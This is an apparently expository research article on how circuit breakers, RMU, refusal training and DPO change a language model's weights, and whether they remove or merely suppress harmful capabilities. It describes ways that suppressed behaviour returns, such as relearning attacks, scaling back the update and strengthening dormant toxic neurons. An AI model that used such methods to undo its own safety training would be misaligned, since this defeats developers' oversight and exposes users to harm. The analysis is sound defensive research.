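# How far safety training moves a model's weights, and whether the change can be undone

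## Safety training on internal activations, and the weight change it leaves

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. Developers usually finish with safety training, further training meant to stop the model from helping with things such as weapons and fraud. Most safety training is based only on the model's output. A smaller family of methods, called representation-level defences, acts on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. These methods aim to make the activations useless when the model processes harmful or hazardous material. Two examples are circuit breakers and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), both published in 2024.

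Both kinds of training change the weights. The *original model* is the model before safety training, with weights θ₀, and the *defended model* is the same model afterwards, with weights θ₁. Anyone who has both can subtract θ₀ from θ₁ and study the size, structure and location of the change. The purpose is to find out whether the training destroyed the computation behind harmful output or only blocked it, which can't be determined from the defended model's answers.

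### How weights produce outputs

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of one) into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which a matrix W takes a vector x and returns Wx. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) count four weight matrices in the attention module and two in the MLP. Each module adds its result to the running vector. After the last layer, one more matrix converts that vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same.

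For a single matrix, the *update* is ΔW = W₁ − W₀, and multiplying by an input gives

W₁x = W₀x + ΔWx.

On the same input x, the defended matrix returns the original result plus a correction, whose size depends on both x and ΔW. Deeper layers also receive a different x because the layers before them have changed. The same update can leave the output unchanged for one kind of input and change it greatly for another. According to the null-space account, ordinary safety fine-tuning produces an update of this kind.

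### The circuit-breaker and RMU objectives

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train on two collections of text: harmful content, and a *retain set* of ordinary conversations on which the model should stay as it was. Write h₀(x) and h₁(x) for the activations of the original and the defended model at some chosen layer, on text x. The two loss terms, which training tries to make small, are

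rerouting loss = ReLU( h₀(x) · h₁(x) / (‖h₀(x)‖ ‖h₁(x)‖) ), for harmful x

retain loss = ‖h₀(x) − h₁(x)‖, for harmless x.

The fraction in the rerouting loss is the cosine of the angle between the two activation vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the loss stops pushing the vectors apart once they reach a right angle. The retain loss is plain Euclidean distance. The total loss is a weighted sum of the two. At step t of T, the rerouting loss has coefficient k(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss has coefficient k·t/2T, where k is a constant (5 for the Mistral-7B model, 10 for Llama-3-8B). Training starts with almost all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally.

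Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, so its activations on such a request are largely those of a refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from the training examples and kept only the harmful replies, which produce the activations that the training is meant to disrupt.

Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained for 150 steps of 16 examples, which took 20 minutes on one GPU. The share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. Scores on standard capability tests were nearly unchanged. In a later comparison, *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) found fluency close to zero in three of the four models to which they applied circuit breakers. However, they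 rated fluency on replies to harmful prompts, where the method is partly meant to produce broken text.

RMU comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who also built the test they measured it on: multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Here the harmful collection is a *forget set*, drawn from biology papers and from security-related documents on GitHub, and the retain set is Wikipedia text. The losses are

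forget loss = ‖h₁(x) − c·u‖², for x in the forget set

retain loss = ‖h₁(x) − h₀(x)‖², for x in the retain set,

and the total is the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss. The vector u has length one and a random direction, which stays fixed throughout training; c is a scaling factor that sets how long the target vector is; λ sets how much the retain term counts. Getting c right takes work. Zou and colleagues complain of the tuning it needs, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant, AdapRMU, that adjusts c to the size of the activations on the forget set.

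Li and colleagues found that it was enough to compute the loss at one layer ℓ and update only layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ. On Zephyr-7B, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing gives 25% on both. Accuracy on MMLU, an exam benchmark of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

If RMU drove its forget loss to zero, every hazardous token would have the same activation at layer ℓ, so that activation could not be used to distinguish one hazardous text from another. A rerouting loss of zero is a weaker condition, requiring only that each harmful activation be at right angles to the original one. Rotating the original activations by 90 degrees would satisfy it and keep all their information. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models behave in either of these ways.

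*Ordinary safety fine-tuning* puts its losses on outputs only. These losses depend on π(y|x), the probability that the model assigns to reply y after prompt x. Refusal training raises that probability for refusals. Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, lowers it for the text to be forgotten by minimising log π(y|x). That loss has no floor and can wreck the model, so negative preference optimisation (NPO) tames it. In the form that Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning, give it, the loss is

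−(2/β) log σ( −β log( π₁(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ),

averaged over the forget set, where π₀ and π₁ are the probabilities under the original and the defended model, β is a positive constant and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Once the defended model finds y much less likely than the original did, the loss flattens and the pressure stops. A retain term often accompanies such losses, for instance one that penalises any divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities on harmless text.

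Output losses don't constrain how the model produces the required text internally. This problem motivated circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training adds refusal states but leaves the harmful states reachable for anyone who gets past them. Activation losses have a similar gap, because they specify the activations at one or two layers but contain no term for the weights. Many different updates could satisfy them, including some that dismantle the old computation and some that only alter its result.

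### Distance, rank and LoRA

The simplest description of an update is its length. *Weight distance* is the L2 norm of the difference between the weights before and after training, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Dividing it by the norm of the original weights gives a relative distance. Researchers compute weight distance for a whole model or for parts of it; *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) computes it for each transformer block.

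A small case shows what this number leaves out. Take a matrix with two inputs and two outputs:

```
W₀ = | 3  0 |     ΔW = | 0.2  0.4 |     W₁ = | 3.2  0.4 |
     | 0  4 |          | 0.1  0.2 |          | 0.1  4.2 |
```

The norm of W₀ is √(9 + 16) = 5, and that of ΔW is √(0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.04) = 0.5, so the relative distance is 10%. All four entries have changed, but W₀ and W₁ both return (6, −4) on the input (2, −1). On the input (1, 2), W₀ returns (3, 8) and W₁ returns (4, 8.5), a correction of (1, 0.5). This is because ΔW has *rank one*, meaning that it is a single column, (0.2, 0.1), multiplied by a single row, (1, 2). Its output depends only on the part of the input that lies along (1, 2), and is always a multiple of (0.2, 0.1).

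*Singular value decomposition* extends the same reading to any matrix. It writes ΔW as a sum of rank-one parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

in which each vᵢ is an input direction of length one, each uᵢ an output direction of length one, and the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … give the strength of each part. In the example there is one part, of strength 0.5. Its input direction is (1, 2)/√5 and its output direction (2, 1)/√5. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions, so the squared norm of ΔW is simply the sum of the squared singular values.

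A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values above zero. This count is not much use for trained networks, because ordinary training leaves almost every singular value at least slightly above zero. *Effective rank* is the number of directions needed to account for a stated share of the squared norm. A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.5 has rank three, but its first direction accounts for 98.8% of the squared norm and its first two for 99.8%, so its effective rank at the 99% level is two.

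LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, fixes the rank in advance. Hu and colleagues freeze W₀ and train only two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, so that the layer computes

h = W₀x + BAx.

The update BA cannot have a rank above r, whatever data it is trained on. In the small example, B is the column (0.2, 0.1), A is the row (1, 2) and r is 1. The saving is trivial at this size but large in practice. A square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size Hu and colleagues cite for GPT-3, has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one update to it needs 24,576 numbers. They report that a rank of one or two can be enough to adapt a model of that size to a new task.

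Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers with LoRA, for stability and to protect the model's other abilities, and added its thin matrices to every linear layer from 0 to 20. These matrices cap the rank of the weight update before training begins, so finding a low-rank update in a published circuit-breaker model doesn't show how harmful behaviour is stored in the weights. It would be more informative to measure how much of the allowed rank a defence uses, or what rank it reaches without a cap.

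### Removal and suppression

One hypothesis, *removal*, is that the weights that used to produce the harmful output no longer encode it. The other, *suppression*, is that they still do, but something the training added diverts the result before it becomes text. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) states the ideal of removal: the mutual information between the weights and the forget set should approach zero, meaning that a full inspection of the weights would reveal nothing about the set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, at which training has weakened the knowledge inside the model without eliminating it.

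If safety training removes content, it has to overwrite the weights that hold it, so many weights must change when the content is spread over many of them. Training that only diverts the model from the content can leave a smaller ΔW. But a large ΔW is weak evidence of removal. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) points out that a random or destructive update also moves a model far from its starting weights, without selectively removing anything.

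The rank of an update is also a clue to whether training suppressed knowledge or erased it, but it isn't proof. Suppressing knowledge by diverting hazardous inputs takes little more than a direction that identifies them and a direction to push them along, so it fits a low effective rank. Removing thousands of unrelated facts should take many directions. But a low-rank update can also erase one narrow piece of the old computation. In the 2×2 example, changing only the 4 to a 0 is a rank-one update, and it completely erases the matrix's response to its second input.

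Recovery is the best test for separating the hypotheses. If the content is still in the weights, weakening the diversion should bring much of it back quickly, including items the model was not shown again. If the content is gone, the defended model has to relearn it, with about as much training as a model without it would need. Subtracting the whole update can't distinguish the hypotheses, because it restores the original model under either one (W₁ − ΔW = W₀). Hu and colleagues list this as a convenience of LoRA for switching between tasks. The informative experiments scale the update back only partway, remove some of its directions, or train the defended model further on data that do not contain the missing content.

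Testing the defended model's answers cannot show whether the training removed hazardous knowledge or only suppressed it, because either could produce refusals, gibberish or scores near chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own question-answering scores and add a second measurement. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to pick the right answer on half of the hazardous questions, then tested the probes on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, and Li and colleagues conclude that RMU does not merely hide the information.

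Probes cannot show that RMU has removed hazardous information from a model's weights, because they read only activations. RMU trains the activations on hazardous text to match a fixed random vector, so from that layer on, a probe reads the result of processing a scrambled input. The probes do show that the information is no longer present in those activations, at least in a form a linear classifier can read. But RMU updates the weights of only three layers, and the other layers still encode whatever they did before.

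The surveys also contradict Li and colleagues. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers intend. They class RMU as suppression, because it redirects the activations while the model may still encode the data. They class gradient ascent and NPO as intended to remove the data, but note a growing number of findings that these methods may only suppress it in practice.

### Retraining from scratch as the reference

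Unlearning research has a clear standard for removal, which is a new model trained from a random start, with the same algorithm, on all the data except the forget set. The forget set therefore has no influence on this retrained model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) use this standard to define resistance to *relearning*, the return of suppressed content after further training. An unlearned model is resistant if, after both models get the same further training, it does no better on the forget set than the retrained model.

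The experiments used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. After several unlearning methods, accuracy on a forget set of unusual images was around 50%, and further training on only the retain set raised it to nearly 100%. A model retrained without the forget set stayed at 50% after the same further training. The initial 50% therefore does not by itself show that unlearning was incomplete, since a model that has never seen the images also gets half of them right.

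The same check is possible in language models when the forget set is artificial. In TOFU, a benchmark built on invented authors, a model learns the facts through fine-tuning, so making a reference model that never saw some of them takes one more fine-tuning run and no new pretraining. Chen and colleagues report results for such a reference model for Llama-3.2-1B, scoring how much of the forget text can be extracted. After further training on a mix of forget and retain data, the reference model's score rose from 0.064 to 0.071, while the RMU model's rose from 0.105 to 0.742.

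For the defences that matter to safety, there is usually no model retrained without the unwanted data. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper on stopping models from inventing software packages, calls exact unlearning intractable at scale because it requires full retraining. Siddiqui and colleagues raise a more basic problem. If the aim is to remove the ability to build a biological weapon but keep general biology, nobody can list the training documents responsible, and a capable model may infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

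Comparison with a model retrained without the unwanted data is meaningless for circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had another language model write their harmful examples, so the original model had presumably never trained on them, and a model retrained without them would just be the original. Circuit breakers are meant to remove an ability that doesn't come from any particular set of documents, so the original model is the only fixed point for comparison.

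## What ordinary safety fine-tuning changes in the weights

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how ordinary safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights. They argue that refusal training, preference optimisation and unlearning all make a small change to the MLP weights, which acts mainly on unsafe inputs. The change adds a new component to the activations of those inputs and leaves the rest of the computation roughly as it was. If they are right, ordinary safety fine-tuning suppresses harmful output without removing the computation that produces it.

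### An artificial language with refusals

Safety training on real models is hard to study in isolation. Nobody can list every input a model should refuse, and Meta did not release a version of Llama-2 with instruction training but no safety training. Jain and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing a language and training a small model on it themselves.

An instruction in this language has operators, which stand for tasks, and operands, which stand for what the tasks apply to. In "design a cycle", "design" is the operator and "cycle" is the operand. The artificial operands are strings of 15 to 25 symbols generated by a random grammar. Each operator is a substitution rule that swaps every symbol for another. An instruction names two operators, and the model has to output the result of applying both. If one operator turns p into q and the other turns q into r, the correct output for p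 p p is r r r.

Whether an instruction is unsafe depends on the combination of the task and its subject. Designing a cycle and telling the history of bombs are harmless, but designing a bomb is not. Jain and colleagues imitated this by dividing the grammar's branches into two sets. Of the ten operators in the safety training data, eight are safe on strings from the first set, but only two are safe on strings from the second. Six operators are safe on one kind of string and unsafe on the other, so the model can't identify unsafe instructions from the operator alone. The correct response to an unsafe instruction is a row of identical null tokens, which stands in for a refusal.

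The model has about three million weights, in six transformer blocks that pass on vectors of 192 numbers. Jain and colleagues first trained it for 100,000 steps to learn the grammar and follow every instruction, safe or not. This gave them the original model. From it they made several defended models, each with 10,000 steps of safety training. Write y⁺ for the response they wanted and y⁻ for the one they didn't. On an unsafe instruction, y⁺ is the row of null tokens and y⁻ is the instructed output; on a safe one it is the other way round. The three losses are

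refusal training: −log π₁(y⁺|x)

unlearning: −log π₁(y⁺|x) + γ log π₁(y⁻|x)

DPO: −log σ( β log( π₁(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − γ log( π₁(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ),

where β and γ are positive constants and σ is the same function as in NPO. Unlearning here is refusal training plus gradient ascent on the unwanted response. DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, also pushes the two responses apart, but it measures each probability against the original model's. Jain and colleagues ran every method at two learning rates, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵.

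The three methods performed almost equally well on ordinary test instructions. All the defended models were at least 98.6% accurate on safe instructions and at least 99.6% accurate on unsafe ones, where only null tokens counted as correct.

For comparison with real models, Jain and colleagues used Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and their chat versions. They wrote about 50 instructions in the same operator-and-operand form, such as "write" with "story" or "steal" with "money", then used GPT-4 to expand the set to 500 safe and 500 unsafe instructions.

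### Separate clusters of activations

Jain and colleagues began with the activations inside the MLP, just after its first matrix and the nonlinear function that follows it. At each layer they computed the mean activation over safe inputs, μ_S, and over unsafe inputs, μ_U. For an input with activation a, they then took

τ = ‖a − μ_U‖ − ‖a − μ_S‖,

which is positive if the activation lies nearer the safe mean and negative if it lies nearer the unsafe one. After safety training, the average τ for safe inputs and the average for unsafe inputs moved apart, most of all in the deeper layers. The gap was wider after DPO and unlearning than after refusal training, and wider at the higher learning rate. So the methods that looked alike in their outputs differed inside. The Llama chat models had similar clusters, which were missing in the base version of Llama-2.

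The unsafe cluster also changed shape. Jain and colleagues computed each cluster's covariance matrix, which describes how far its activations spread in each direction. The matrix's singular values measure the spread along its main directions, and their sum, the *nuclear norm*, measures the total spread. In the sixth block of the model trained with DPO, the largest singular value made up about 62% of the nuclear norm for unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe inputs. After training, the unsafe activations varied mainly along a single line, while the spread of the safe ones had hardly changed.

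This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped distinguishing one unsafe input from another. A direction can come to dominate because its own spread has grown while the others stay as wide as before, and the top singular value was the one that safety training changed most. The task also encourages this, because every unsafe instruction has the same correct output and the last layers have little need to keep the inputs apart. Jain and colleagues give a similar explanation for why the defended models' top output score became less sensitive to small changes in an unsafe input and more sensitive to small changes in a safe one.

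### The left null space

To find out which weights produce the clusters, Jain and colleagues analysed the update ΔW using four spaces that every matrix has. The *column space* contains every output vector the matrix can produce, and the *left null space* contains the vectors at right angles to all of these. The *row space* contains the input directions to which the matrix responds, and the *null space* contains the inputs for which it returns zero.

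A small example shows how the four fit together. Let W₀ map (x, y) to (x, y, 0), and let ΔW map (x, y) to (0, 0, 0.5y):

```
W₀ = | 1  0 |     ΔW = | 0  0   |     W₁ = | 1  0   |
     | 0  1 |          | 0  0   |          | 0  1   |
     | 0  0 |          | 0  0.5 |          | 0  0.5 |
```

In this example, (1, 0) is a safe input and (0, 1) is an unsafe one. W₀ and W₁ both map the safe input to (1, 0, 0). W₀ maps the unsafe input to (0, 1, 0), while W₁ maps it to (0, 1, 0.5). For the unsafe input, W₁ therefore adds a nonzero third component to the output and leaves the first two unchanged.

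Suppose a later layer computes the score for answering by adding the first two components, and the score for refusing by tripling the third. The safe input gets 1 for answering and 0 for refusing. The unsafe input gets 1 for answering, the same as before safety training, but 1.5 for refusing, so the model refuses.

The column space of W₀ consists of all vectors whose third component is zero. The left null space of W₀ consists of the vectors (0, 0, c), and every output of ΔW lies there. Jain and colleagues report this pattern, but they summarise it loosely as safety training sending unsafe inputs into the null space of the weights. Taken literally, that would be a different and much stronger finding, about the inputs to W₀ rather than the outputs of ΔW. W₀ would return zero for any input in its null space, so the old computation would stop at that layer. In the example, this can happen only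 to the input (0, 0). The only nonzero inputs in the example that fall into a null space are the safe ones, which lie in the null space of ΔW.

In the trained models, Jain and colleagues focused on the last two blocks, where the clusters were clearest, and on the first MLP matrix in each, which maps 192 numbers to 768. They kept the singular directions that account for 99% of the squared norm of W₀ and treated their span as its column space. For each output direction of ΔW, they computed the sine of the angle between it and that space. The sine is 0 if the old matrix already used the direction and 1 if the direction is entirely new. The sines were very large, rose gradually during safety training, and were larger than in a baseline model given further instruction training without refusals.

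The comparison with the baseline matters more than the size of the sines, because any unstructured change would give a high sine. A matrix with 192 inputs and 768 outputs has a column space of at most 192 dimensions. A random direction in the output space would therefore have, on average, at least three quarters of its squared length outside that column space, which corresponds to a sine of about 0.87. Ordinary instruction training, the baseline, stays closer to the old column space than this safety training does.

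Jain and colleagues found the same pattern in the second MLP matrix, which turns the 768 numbers back into 192. Because the old matrix, W₀, has more inputs than outputs, its outputs may span all 192 dimensions, leaving no exact left null space. The 99% threshold gives an approximate one, made up of directions that W₀ uses only weakly. For this matrix, the safe conclusion is that the update acts in output directions where the old weights had little effect.

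The selectivity of ΔW shows in its input directions. Jain and colleagues scaled each input vector a to length one and computed σᵢvᵢᵀa for the fifteen strongest input directions of ΔW. This number is the size of the correction that the input receives through direction i. The worked example has one direction, (0, 1), with strength 0.5, so the number is 0.5 for the unsafe input and 0 for the safe one. The trained models came close to this ideal, with large values for unsafe inputs on a few leading directions and values near zero for safe inputs. The contrast grew during training and was stronger for DPO and at the higher learning rate. Unsafe inputs that the defended models still answered had activations resembling those of safe inputs, and ΔW corrected them very little.

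One matrix in one layer might not matter much to the whole network, so Jain and colleagues also compared the activations of the original and defended models layer by layer. Activations for unsafe inputs moved steadily further with depth into directions that the original model's activations had not used. Activations for safe inputs showed no such trend.

The worked example is more favorable to the account than a trained network would be in one respect. After the first MLP matrix, the network applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each of the 768 numbers separately. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers or nearly zero. In the example, the new component has a coordinate to itself, so GELU leaves the old output alone. In a trained network, a direction in the left null space usually involves many coordinates at once, and adding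 it can push some of them below zero, where GELU shrinks their values to near zero. The old result W₀x is therefore intact only until GELU is applied. How much of it gets through GELU depends on the network and can't be determined from the angles between weight matrices.

### Scaling the update up and down

The evidence so far is observational, in that it describes ΔW without changing it. Jain and colleagues also intervened, by evaluating models with weights

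W₀ + αΔW

for ten values of α from 0 to 1.5. At α = 0 this is the original model and at α = 1 the defended one. Values in between interpolate, and values above 1 extrapolate, continuing in the direction of training beyond the point where training stopped.

They reasoned that if ΔW works mainly on unsafe inputs, changing α should alter behaviour on those inputs and leave behaviour on safe ones much as it was. The measurements were consistent with this. As α rose, the safe and unsafe clusters moved further apart, the spread of the unsafe cluster became more concentrated along one direction, and the angle between old and new activations grew for unsafe inputs. That angle was always larger for unsafe inputs than for safe ones. The clusters also separated gradually along the line from the weights of Llama-2 7B to those of its chat version.

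Jain and colleagues extrapolated the update from plain refusal training, the weakest method, by setting α above 1. This made it harder to get unsafe outputs from the model, with little loss of accuracy on safe instructions. Extrapolating the DPO and unlearning updates gave no comparable gain. Adding the update from one method to a model trained with another could also help. For example, adding the unlearning update to a refusal-trained model made it harder to get unsafe outputs from that model.

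Jain and colleagues also tested models whose weights lay on the straight line between two defended models, such as the refusal-trained and the unlearned one. Accuracy on safe instructions held up along the line. Researchers call this *linear mode connectivity*, meaning that the loss does not rise anywhere between the two sets of weights. The three methods evidently ended up in the same region of weight space and differed mainly in how strongly they protected against unsafe inputs.

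The worked example behaves similarly. Multiplying ΔW by α makes the unsafe input's third component 0.5α and its refusal score 1.5α, while its answer score remains 1. The refusal score exceeds the answer score once α is greater than two thirds, and the gap widens as α increases. The safe input's scores do not change with α.

Interpolation is weak evidence about whether safety fine-tuning removes the old output or only suppresses it. Scaling back the update draws on the original weights, as subtracting it entirely does, so unsafe behaviour would return even if the update had deleted the old output. The experiment does support the claim that the update is selective. The case for suppression rests on the geometric finding that ΔW adds its output mostly alongside that of W₀ and does not cancel it.

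### How far the account carries

Most of this evidence comes from a model thousands of times smaller than Llama-2, trained on an artificial language with one refusal token. Real refusals vary in wording, and real harmful requests aren't marked by their grammar. It may also be easy for a network this small to devote a few directions to a distinction that is so sharp in its training data. Jain and colleagues built the task to match what they took to be the structure of real instructions, and their main reason for thinking it does is that they found matching results on Llama.

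Jain and colleagues acknowledge a confound in the Llama results. They had no Llama-2 with instruction training alone, so they compared the base model with the chat model, and the difference between those includes everything Meta did after pretraining. The base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, and teaching it to do so could account for some of the clustering and some of the update's projection into the left null space. The artificial-language experiments avoid this confound by including a baseline model. Without one, the Llama comparison shows that the same geometry occurs in large models, but not that it comes from safety training.

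*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) separated general alignment from safety-only training on five Llama and Qwen models and found no linear subspace of weights or activations specific to safety. It also reports that harmful and useful prompts produce overlapping activations. This weakens Jain and colleagues' picture of two neat clusters but doesn't refute it, because two groups can lie in the same subspace and still sit apart within it. Jain and colleagues measured distances to cluster means, while Ponkshe and colleagues measured how far the leading directions of two groups coincide.

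The weight analysis also covers only the MLP matrices, mainly in the last two of six blocks. It leaves out attention, through which a model combines an operator with its operand, and earlier layers could have changed in other ways. The interventions scale the whole update, so they can't show that the part in the left null space causes the refusals. Deleting only that part and counting the refusals that remain would be a more direct test.

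### Preference optimisation and toxic text

Evidence for suppression had come from a natural-language setting a few months earlier. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied how DPO stops GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers, from producing toxic text. Their analysis rests on a way of reading the MLP as a sum over its neurons:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = GELU(kᵢ · x).

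Each neuron has a key vector kᵢ, which determines how strongly the input activates it, and a value vector vᵢ, which it adds to the running activation. A value vector makes some words more likely and others less likely.

Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on about 560,000 online comments to detect toxic text, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then found 128 value vectors that point in the same direction as the probe. Many of the top ones raised the probability of swear words and insults. Subtracting just one of these vectors from the last layer's activation made the model's text markedly less toxic, so the vectors contribute to toxic output.

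The safety training used direct preference optimization (DPO) on 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, with one toxic and one non-toxic continuation in each pair. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic output, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely moved the weights. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its value before fine-tuning. (A cosine of 0.99 alone would still allow a relative change of about 14%, but they also report very small differences in norm.) The toxic neurons activated less because their input changed. Small shifts in many earlier value vectors added up to an offset in the running activation, which moved it out of the region where those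 neurons respond.

The shifts in the value vectors mostly pointed in the opposite direction to the offset they produced. Most of these neurons are inactive on these prompts, and GELU gives an inactive neuron a slightly negative output, which reverses the sign of its value vector's contribution. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads the change so thinly because its loss includes a term that keeps the trained model close to the original. They contrast this with earlier work on fine-tuning without such a term, which found localised changes in late layers.

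Lee and colleagues tested whether the toxic neurons were intact but inactive by making them easier to activate. They strengthened the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the defended model, and its toxicity score returned to 0.458, just above the original 0.453, with no rise in perplexity. They gave the model no new toxic text, so the capacity must have been in the weights throughout. This is more direct evidence of suppression than any of Jain and colleagues' geometric results, although it concerns a single, rather diffuse behaviour in an old, small model.

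In a follow-up co-authored with Lee, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected half of the explanation. To measure how much of DPO's effect the toxic neurons account for, they set chosen neurons in the original model to those neurons' average activations after DPO, then measured toxicity again. If DPO reduced toxicity only by quieting the toxic neurons, changing those neurons alone should reproduce its effect. The table gives the average toxicity scores, which come from a different classifier than the one Lee and colleagues used.

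| Model | Original | After DPO | Original, 256 toxic neurons set to post-DPO values | Original, four groups of neurons set to post-DPO values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral, and about 3% or less in Llama and Gemma. The rest comes from slight shifts across all MLP neurons. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of these neurons push less towards toxicity and the others push more, so the reduction is the net effect of shifts that partly cancel. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that push less into four groups, by whether their value vectors point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations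 are positive or negative. Setting the activations in all four groups to their post-DPO levels came close to the effect of DPO in two models and exceeded it in the other two, probably because this left out the neurons that push more towards toxicity after DPO.

Yang and colleagues then tested a method that involved no safety training. They kept the original weights and shifted the activations of the 55% of neurons most aligned with the toxicity probe by 1% each, up or down depending on the neuron's group. In all four models, this reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did, though the generated text matched reference sentences less closely. Since toxicity can fall this much with every original weight in place, the reduction under DPO is not evidence that DPO removed anything.

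Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities. They suspect, but did not test, that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the network could expose those capabilities. Their sorting of neurons into four groups depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2 Medium, most value vectors pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, so the four groups were no longer meaningful.

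A change spread over every neuron is compatible with Jain and colleagues' finding that a few directions account for most of the effect, because a single direction can involve every neuron in a layer. The rank-one update in the earlier 2×2 example likewise altered all four entries of its matrix. The mechanisms differ, though. In Jain and colleagues' account, the old matrix still computes its result on an unsafe input, and the update adds a signal that leads to refusal. In GPT-2, the offset keeps the toxic neurons from responding, so part of the old computation doesn't run, although its weights remain.

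### Why activation losses need a different update

An update that only adds a signal orthogonal to the old output can't satisfy the circuit-breaker rerouting loss, which requires a cosine of zero between the old and new outputs. In the worked example, these outputs for the unsafe input are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.5), and their cosine is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. Enlarging the third component lowers the cosine, but it would have to grow from 0.5 to about 10 to bring the cosine down to 0.1, and no finite value would bring it to zero.

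To make the unsafe input's output orthogonal to the original, the update has to cancel the old output. If ΔW maps (x, y) to (0, −y, y), the unsafe input's output becomes (0, 0, 1), while the safe input's output is still unchanged. This update still has rank one, but its norm is √2, or about 1.41, compared with 0.5 for the update that only adds a signal. RMU also has to cancel the old activation, because it requires replacing it with a fixed vector. On this reasoning, both defences should change the weights more than refusal training does, unless they can spread the change over enough layers to keep it small in each. The output still contains y, as it would after any 90-degree rotation, but in the third component.

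## How large the weight change is

In the published distances, RMU moves the weights about as far as methods whose losses apply only to outputs, though one would expect a method that has to cancel old activations to move them further. Chen and colleagues ran several unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-1B, with some of TOFU's invented authors as the forget set. RMU moved the weights by 0.769, and three methods with losses on outputs only moved them by 0.569 to 0.875.

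### From a distance to a change per weight

Dividing a weight distance by the square root of the number of weights gives the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per weight. Llama-3.2-1B has about 1.2 billion weights, so for RMU this is

0.769 / √1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.769 / 34,600 ≈ 0.00002.

The calculation averages the change over the whole model. If the change were confined to three of the sixteen layers, about 180 million weights in total, the average change per weight in those three layers would be about 0.00006.

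In another experiment, Chen and colleagues set the largest 3% of the model's MLP weights to zero, which moved the model by 236. Zeroing a weight moves it by its own size, so 236 is the norm of those weights, and the norm of the whole model must be larger. RMU's change of 0.769 is therefore less than 0.33% of the model's norm. The roughly 24 million zeroed weights have a root-mean-square size of 0.048. If the MLP weights roughly follow a bell curve, a typical one has a size of about 0.02, a thousand times RMU's average change.

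The training settings explain much of this. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists peak learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ for TOFU, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the original training of Llama-3-8B. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, a change of 0.00002 is about two full steps in the same direction.

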